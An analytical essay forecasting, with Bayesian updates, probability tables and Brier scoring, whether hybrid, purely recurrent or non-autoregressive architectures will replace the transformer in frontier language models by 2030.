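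It matters when a laboratory keeps a design for a second generation, because by then it has found the faults that its small tests missed and is still willing to pay for another training run. A model should count as a second generation only if it has a new main training run. MiniMax-M1 reused the main run of Text-01, so a looser rule would have counted it in June 2025, four months before MiniMax abandoned linear attention. K3.1 Pro doesn't count either, since Moonshot built it from K3.

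Adoption by a second laboratory shows that a design works outside the team that invented it. For open models, anyone can check this in the configuration file, a text file that lists the model's layers. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) reports that the file for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash lists 34 of its 45 layers as Kimi-type linear attention. That would have been a strong signal if Z.ai had gone on to use these layers in its main model, but GLM-5.4 doesn't appear to have linear attention.

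Alibaba's use of hybrids adds less to the evidence from Moonshot's than it seems to. *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* (Dborin, 2026) derives the layers in the Qwen and Kimi models as successive steps in one family. If the delta rule has a weakness that appears only at larger scale, it will probably affect both companies' models.

### Software, chips and prices

Programmers will add serving support for almost any open model that people want to run, so basic support is an early but weak signal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, released vLLM code together with Kimi Linear, nine months before K3 came out. Prefix caching, speculative decoding and split serving take much more work to support, so it is a stronger signal when all three run well. But vLLM's prefix caching already works for several hybrids, and none of them is publicly confirmed to have used close to a tenth of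 the training compute of the largest run.

Developing a chip with special hardware for recurrent layers would be a more expensive commitment, made years before the chips arrive. It would still be only a moderate signal, because chip makers can misjudge demand and a chip that suits linear attention may suit transformers too. An order from a leading laboratory would be stronger evidence than the chip's announcement. Etched's transformer-only chip is weak evidence against a coming change.

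Price cuts are poor evidence about architecture. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a model already on sale, by 80% (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026, *BDH-CQ*). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the cut came from better software, newer chips, a smaller profit margin or a change to the model. A longer context is equally ambiguous, because compressed attention can also provide one.

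### The weak signals of 2026

The most prominent event was Noam Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI. Shazeer co-invented the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models. The Information reported the move on June 17, and *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes his announcement. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Shazeer would lead architecture research, according to 虎嗅网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026).

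*谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* (龙), citing The Information, describes Shazeer's job at OpenAI as work on both new architectures and further development of the existing transformer. OpenAI would want him for either task, so hiring him doesn't show that it is preparing a successor. He was also an early promoter of mixture-of-experts, which reduced the compute transformers need without replacing their attention.

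Moves like this are also common. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). The article also says that Nvidia had hired the team of Ashish Vaswani, another inventor of the transformer. A forecaster who raised the probability of a new architecture after each such move would soon become certain of one without any experimental evidence. According to 虎嗅网, Shazeer himself warned on a podcast that a change that helps a small model may not help at the largest scale.

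Jerry Tworek's new laboratory aims more directly at replacing the transformer. Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation to develop architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In August, Axios (2026) found a securities filing in which the company sought up to $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's top speed, that sum would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run may already have used 5 × 10²⁷. Core Automation would fall short of a tenth of that even if it spent the full $500 million on one run, so a richer laboratory would have to adopt its design for it to compete at frontier scale.

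Tworek gives a reason to expect faster change. In an interview that 许 summarises in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, Tworek argues that nobody has replaced the transformer because trying alternatives cost too much, and that coding agents could shorten an experiment from a month to a day. This is a claim about the hazard rate, so a forecaster who has already raised that rate for AI-assisted research shouldn't raise it again because Tworek agrees. Tworek's forecasting record isn't reassuring either. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that in 2024 Tworek thought artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2025.

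The company could also succeed without satisfying any version of the question. According to 机器之心, Tworek and co-founder Rohan Anil mainly want a model that keeps learning after release, and they don't think it has to discard the transformer entirely. A full-attention transformer that updated some of its parameters during use might be a historic advance, but it would not satisfy version A or B, or version C if it generated tokens one at a time.

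Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, has at least published a result for its model BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, a recurrent memory related to linear attention, and a loop that refines an answer in vectors instead of writing out its reasoning. A large language model of this type could matter for versions B and C. Engdahl and colleagues tested BDH-CQ on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. With two attempts per task, the model solved 118 of 400 public tasks (29.5%) at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per task.

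The comparison with OpenAI is less impressive than the saving of up to 11 times in the headline of Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2% and cost 57 times as much as BDH-CQ, or 11 times after OpenAI's price cut. But Pathway's figure covers only chip time, while OpenAI's is a retail price that also has to cover its other costs. BDH-CQ had also trained on puzzles of this kind, and Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* acknowledges that it is a specialised model competing with general-purpose ones.

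Pathway's result has little outside confirmation. The benchmark's organisers report record scores only on hidden tasks, to limit overfitting (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), but Pathway used the public ones. The "independent" auditors are co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser says he replicated the result, but Pathway (2026) names him among its investors and advisors. His support is odd evidence anyway, since he also defended the transformer in 2026.

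Engdahl and colleagues also found a limit to how far the model could generalize from its examples, which showed it how to sort two to four bars by length. It sorted five bars almost perfectly, but got only 8 of 24 outputs right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. One example with eight bars raised the eight-bar score to 13 of 24 in a repeat test.

Pathway says early experiments show "Transformer-like scaling laws" from one billion to 600 billion parameters, which is its most relevant claim for forecasting. It published no curves and keeps the model's exact update rules secret, so other groups can't check the claim. Taken literally, "Transformer-like" also implies that the model's scaling exponent is not clearly better than a transformer's. BDH-CQ is a small-model paper and deserves a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise a 12.5% chance of version C to 13.6%.

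### One update with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance of version A, or odds of about 0.67 (0.4/0.6). The 40% is the four-year base rate for replacing a large part of the incumbent in language models, and it includes no evidence about hybrids. A forecaster whose starting figure already reflects Kimi K3 would count that evidence twice by updating on it again.

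Moonshot then trains a successor to K3 from scratch and again uses linear attention in at least half of the layers. If version A will come true, the chance of seeing this might be 80%. If it won't, the chance might still be 40%, because the savings on long texts can justify a hybrid in a model well below frontier scale. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2, which raises the odds to 1.33 and the probability to 1.33/2.33, or 57%.

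If Moonshot dropped the hybrid instead, the ratio would be 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the probability would fall to 18%. Dropping the design would be more informative than keeping it because it would be more surprising. The forecaster can check the numbers by averaging the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Before the release, the chance that Moonshot keeps the design is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 56%, which gives a weighted average of 40%. This must equal the starting probability, since nobody can expect in advance to become more confident.

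The 40% in the denominator is the least reliable number here. At 27%, the ratio would be about 3 and the result 67%, while at 53%, the ratio would be about 1.5 and the result 50%. A reader of someone else's forecast should therefore ask how likely the forecaster thought the signal was if no change was coming.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second laboratory also uses Kimi Delta Attention in its next main model. Taken alone, this might have a 70% chance of happening if version A will come true and a 35% chance otherwise, which is again a ratio of 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, which raises the probability of version A from 40% to 73%.

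That is valid only if the second laboratory would have chosen independently of Moonshot, whether or not version A is coming. But it can read Moonshot's paper, copy its code and watch whether Moonshot stays with the design. Once Moonshot has stayed with it, the second laboratory's chance of following might be 80% if version A is coming and 65% if it isn't, which gives an extra ratio of only 1.23.

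| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of version A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% |
| Moonshot keeps its hybrid | 2 | 57% |
| A second laboratory follows, allowing for copying | 2.5 | 62% |
| A second laboratory follows, treated as independent | 4 | 73% |

Counting the same evidence more than once is a bigger problem with weak signals because there are so many of them. Ten news stories about Pathway, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, would seem to justify raising a forecast from 40% to 52%. If all ten came from one press release, the right figure is 41%. Software support is often redundant too. After two laboratories have released models with the same layers, vLLM will almost certainly support them whether or not version A comes true, so that support adds almost no evidence.

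### What secrecy hides

The public signals come mostly from open developers, who gain users by publishing, and from start-ups, which need investors. A closed laboratory with a better architecture has a reason to keep it secret. If it would announce a switch only one time in ten, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers a 20% chance that it has already switched only to 18%. Failures are even less visible, since MiniMax explained why it abandoned a design but few companies do. The false-alarm column is probably too favorable to matched wins, because laboratories can choose to publish only the comparisons that went well.

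Secrecy can also reverse the meaning of a signal. If a productive research group stops publishing on linear attention after joining a closed laboratory, outsiders usually can't tell whether the work failed or became valuable.

Leaks reveal more about people and projects than about model architecture. Reporters learned of Shazeer's move and his rough duties on the day OpenAI told its staff, but the news revealed nothing about the design of any model. A leaked configuration file would be far more useful than a rumor about a "new architecture", provided it described the finished model rather than one of many experiments.

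A job advertisement for someone to write fast code for state space models is weak evidence, because it shows only that a laboratory is interested, and every large laboratory probably runs such experiments. Repeated advertisements for engineers to keep a recurrent memory working in a live service would be stronger evidence, because a laboratory would pay for that work only if a product needed it.

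Serving behavior gives direct evidence about a model in use, although it is hard to interpret. A tester can send prompts of increasing length and measure how long each new token takes. One H100 would need about 22 milliseconds to read a million-token cache for a model like Kimi K2, and about 9 for one like Kimi K3. Reading DeepSeek V4-Pro's whole cache would take under 3 milliseconds, even though that model has no linear layers. If the time per token barely rises with prompt length, that is therefore evidence against ordinary full attention, but it doesn't show whether the model is a hybrid or uses compressed or sparse attention. Providers may also move long prompts to faster machines or serve fewer users at once, which makes the rise smaller for any architecture.

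Prefix caching may leave a more specific trace, because some providers report how many tokens of a prompt they reused. If that number rose only in steps of thousands of tokens, the service might be restoring saved copies of a recurrent memory, as vLLM does for Kimi K3. But the steps would be smaller if the provider saved copies more often, and rounding for billing could also produce steps. Recall tests with long lists of random pairs could reveal a model that has no exact access to earlier text, which would be useful for version B. They would probably miss a hybrid, because a few full-attention layers are enough to find the pairs.

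## A worked forecast to the end of 2030

Version A, a competitive hybrid, has about a 60% chance of coming true by the end of 2030. Version B, in which no layer keeps keys and values for the whole text, has about a 10% chance. Version C, a model that doesn't generate its output token by token, has about a 12% chance. By the end of 2027, the chances are 24% for A, 1% for B and 2% for C. Each figure is the product of the probabilities of four steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

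| Step | A, 2027 | A, 2030 | B, 2027 | B, 2030 | C, 2027 | C, 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good enough design exists | 98% | 98% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 60% | Evidence for A, judgement for B and C |
| A laboratory trains it with a tenth of the largest known compute | 40% | 85% | 10% | 45% | 15% | 50% | Judgement |
| The model scores high enough | 75% | 90% | 45% | 60% | 45% | 60% | Evidence for A, judgement for B and C |
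| The architecture becomes public | 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 65% | 65% | Judgement |
| All four | 24% | 60% | 1% | 10% | 2% | 12% | Product |

An input counts as evidence in this forecast if a released model or a matched experiment bears directly on it, but its exact value is still a judgment.

Forecasts made by multiplying probabilities like these tend to come out too low, because people set each percentage as if the earlier steps hadn't happened. A laboratory that trains a model without full attention in a very large run will already have seen the design do well in pilots. The score step for B is therefore 60%, far higher than it would be for a recurrent design picked at random.

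### What version A still lacks

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably meets every part of version A except the compute condition. Most of its layers are linear, its weights are public, and its scores are very likely high enough. But the compute condition requires a tenth of Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by the rough estimate for K3, the main run used only about a third of that, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

One more model of the same kind could close that gap. Active parameters rose from 32.6 billion in Kimi K2 to 104.2 billion in K3, according to a summary of K3's technical report. Another 3.2-fold rise, with the same amount of training text, would bring a successor to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough if Grok 4 is still the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If Epoch AI has by then listed a run ten times as large as Grok 4's, which may already exist, the successor will fall short by a factor of nine. The 40%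 estimate for 2027 therefore depends partly on what Epoch AI will be able to find out about the largest runs.

Moonshot may also struggle to keep up. Fortune (2026) reports that its president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to work on efficiency instead. The developers with the strongest reason to build hybrids are thus among those least able to meet the compute condition. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and Moonshot's grows 3.2-fold, the gap widens by more than half every year. By 2030, version A will probably need a richer developer, such as Nvidia, Alibaba or one of the closed laboratories. The 85% reflects the number of such developers and how much a hybrid saves on long texts.

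The score is a smaller worry. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all eight coding tests. But it scored 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 53.3% for Claude Fable 5, so the result would depend somewhat on which tests the Epoch Capabilities Index weights most.

The last step is to estimate the chance of disclosure, assuming that an open developer always reveals the architecture and a closed one does so half the time. If 60% of the likely paths to version A run through open developers, the chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. It is 75% for B, with half the paths open, and 65% for C, with 30% open. C has the smallest open share because the work on reasoning in vectors that could reach this scale is more likely to happen inside closed laboratories.

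### The inputs for version B

Purely recurrent models have matched transformers on average loss but not on recall, so a 50% chance that a good enough design will exist by 2030 seems fair. MiniMax's early history is a reason not to go higher. In late 2023 Yiran Zhong, who later led the architecture design of MiniMax-01, was looking for a company that would try linear attention at hundreds of billions of parameters. 李 reports that Zhong recalls being almost 99% sure it would work, and guesses that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, thought the chance was about half. The project would take up more than 80% of the company's research and development resources.

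MiniMax's model of about 15 billion parameters, which had only linear layers, came close to a transformer. A larger version had trouble finding details in long texts, so the team put some full attention back. They ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before the main run and still missed a weakness in multi-hop reasoning that appeared later. An inventor's confidence and a good result at 15 billion parameters are therefore both poor evidence for version B.

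The largest purely recurrent runs with known figures used about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 200 times less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). A recent, smaller example is Laplace 3B, a three-billion-parameter model from the research company i14 with a fixed memory of 29.5 MB per text. Le Fil IA's *Au-delà du cache KV* (2026) gives its training speed as about 120,000 tokens per second on one Amazon server. At six FLOP per parameter per token, about 730 such servers could do 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A leading laboratory could afford that, so the 45% mostly reflects whether one would want to do it. That probability includes the chance that a laboratory converts a finished transformer instead of starting from scratch.

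The estimate for B also depends heavily on how B treats sparse attention. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the start-up Subquadratic released Savant, a sparse-attention model that accepts four million tokens, on December 2, 2026. If Savant selects from a stored copy of the whole text, as other sparse attention does, it fails B. It would also fail A if its layers still use softmax. The $29 million that Subquadratic raised at its launch would buy only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If B allowed selection from a stored copy, K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash would already have suitable layers, and the probability of B would be close to that of A.

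### The inputs for version C

There is more than one route to version C. Diffusion models have reached 100 billion parameters by conversion, and small models such as BDH-CQ refine their answers in vectors. Rohan Anil, a co-founder of Core Automation, gives a reason why a large laboratory might want models that work in vectors. He regards written reasoning as an inefficient patch for the transformer's fixed number of layers, because every extra step of thought requires another token (机器之心 summarises the interview). Written reasoning takes more computation as models work on harder problems, so the incentive to replace it should get stronger by 2030.

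However, laboratories have built their reinforcement learning, serving software and safety monitoring around written tokens, and no diffusion model has come near the top scores. The 60% chance of a good enough design and the 50% chance of a large run are guesses based on the reasons for and against.

AI-assisted research could justify higher numbers for both B and C, but a preprint by Lu, Bao and colleagues on 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 gives one reason for restraint. It suggests that breakthroughs draw researchers towards the winning approach and narrow the range of ideas available for the next breakthrough (Popular AI, 2026, *Study of 7.2 million papers*). This is still a hypothesis, and AI agents might explore more widely than people do, although the agents tested so far also mostly started from existing designs.

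### Comparison with the starting rates

The 10% forecast for version B is lower than the starting rate for a full replacement of the transformer because the next big change may not be the one that B describes. That starting rate was 22% to 40% within four years, and it rises to between 30% and 51% if research now produces new architectures at one and a half times the old pace. Assuming a 40% chance of a big change, a 35% chance that the new design does without a cache of the whole text, and a 75% chance of disclosure, the probability of B is 10.5%. The 35% is low because successful designs have so far kept some exact access to earlier tokens. B is easier than a full replacement in one respect, since it needs only one competitive model, which is a reason to treat 10% as slightly cautious.

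Two adjustments to Version C's starting estimate of 12.5% nearly cancel out. The faster pace of research raises the chance to 18%, and a 65% chance of disclosure lowers it to 12%.

These are checks on the arithmetic rather than independent estimates, because the same judgements about research speed and secrecy went into both.

### The two most uncertain inputs

Halving any input halves the product, so the inputs with the widest range of reasonable values matter most. For A, these are the large run and the disclosure. For B and C, they are the existence of a good enough design and the large run.

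| Version, by 2030 | Inputs varied | Both low | Central | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large run, 55% to 95%; disclosure, 60% to 95% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| B | Design, 25% to 80%; large run, 20% to 70% | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| C | Design, 35% to 85%; large run, 25% to 75% | 3% | 12% | 25% |

Version A stays ahead of B and C throughout these ranges. The order of B and C is not meaningful, since a small change in either input would reverse it.

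### Why a median date says little

For version A, the probability passes 50% around early 2030. This median date is useful because most reasonable changes to the inputs move it by only a few years.

Forecasters who agree on the probability of version B by the end of 2030 can still have very different median dates for it. The table assumes that this probability is 10% and that, if B ever happens, it has the same chance of happening each year until it does.

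| Chance that B ever happens | Median date |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2053 |
| 70% | 2059 |
| 55% | 2074 |
| 45% | None |

The median depends almost entirely on the first column, for which there is hardly any evidence. Someone who thinks the best possible design may well include exact lookup of earlier tokens could easily put 55% or 45% there, and the median is 2074 at 55% but doesn't exist at 45%. Giving a probability for a fixed date avoids this problem.

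### Published forecasts with dates

Few people have published dated forecasts about architecture. A comment in a 2025 forum discussion describes a scenario in which an architecture of moderately different lineage appears in 2027, overtakes transformers in 2029, and then makes AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast. The scenario assumes that a big architectural innovation happens and that artificial general intelligence arrives in 2033, so it is a guess about timing and gives no probability that the innovation will happen. The timing fits the figures for versions B and C, which put nearly all of their probability after 2027. But "moderately different" could also describe a hybrid, in which case the closest comparison is version A.

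Yann LeCun made a bolder forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, when he gave the current paradigm of language models another three to five years, or until January 2030 at the latest. Taken at face value, this would make B or C much more likely than 10% or 12%. But LeCun was talking about a wider change than a new kind of layer, and he has a start-up that depends on that change.

Scott Alexander's Lindy estimate in Astral Codex Ten predicts when somebody will develop a new paradigm, so it should be compared with the first step in the table, not the final probability. The 50% and 60% for that step are higher than the Lindy figure of about 30% for 2030 because a design that matches the transformer is easier to find than one that improves on it as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

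*From AGI to ASI* (2026) declines to make such a forecast. It expects true paradigm shifts mostly when the current paradigm reaches its limits, and calls predicting them "near impossible". The wide ranges for B and C partly support this, but a range of 2% to 25% still excludes most probabilities. It is also more useful than Sam Altman's bet on a new architecture, which can't be proved wrong because it has no date.

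### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. The first useful test will be the forecast for Version A by the end of 2027. The 24% forecast will score 0.06 if it doesn't happen and 0.58 if it does. If the true chance is 24%, the expected score is 0.24 × 0.58 + 0.76 × 0.06, or about 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would score either way, and better than the expected 0.24 for a forecast of 0%. A forecaster therefore does best on average by giving an honest probability.

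One result can't show whether 24% was right. The forecasts of 1% for B and 2% for C will almost certainly score well at the end of 2027, but so would any other forecast that favored the transformer.

A forecast's score also depends on when it was made. On Metaculus, the probability that transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027 rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% by late 2025. If transformers do still lead on that date, those forecasts will score 0.078, 0.010 and 0.0004. Scoring only the last one would reward people for waiting, so a forecaster should record each probability with its date and average the scores over the whole period.

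### When to revise it

A new entry at the top of Epoch AI's list should change the forecast for version A immediately. If Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a new model, the chance of a large enough hybrid run by the end of 2027 might fall from 40% to 20%, cutting the forecast for that date from 24% to 12%. Moonshot's next main model will matter almost as much, especially if the company discloses how many tokens it was trained on.

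For version B, the result to watch for is a recurrent model trained from scratch with at least 10²⁴ FLOP that matches a transformer on recall and multi-hop reasoning in texts of 100,000 tokens. That could raise the chance of a good enough design from 50% to 80%, and the probability of B from 10% to 16%. If a leading laboratory confirmed that it was training a model at the required scale to reason in vectors, only the model's score would remain in doubt, and the probability of version C would rise to around 60%.

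If 2027 ends without a qualifying hybrid, the chance of version A by 2030 should fall from 60% to just under 50%, because 24 of the 60 percentage points were for the period that has passed. The chance of version B should fall only from 10% to 9%.
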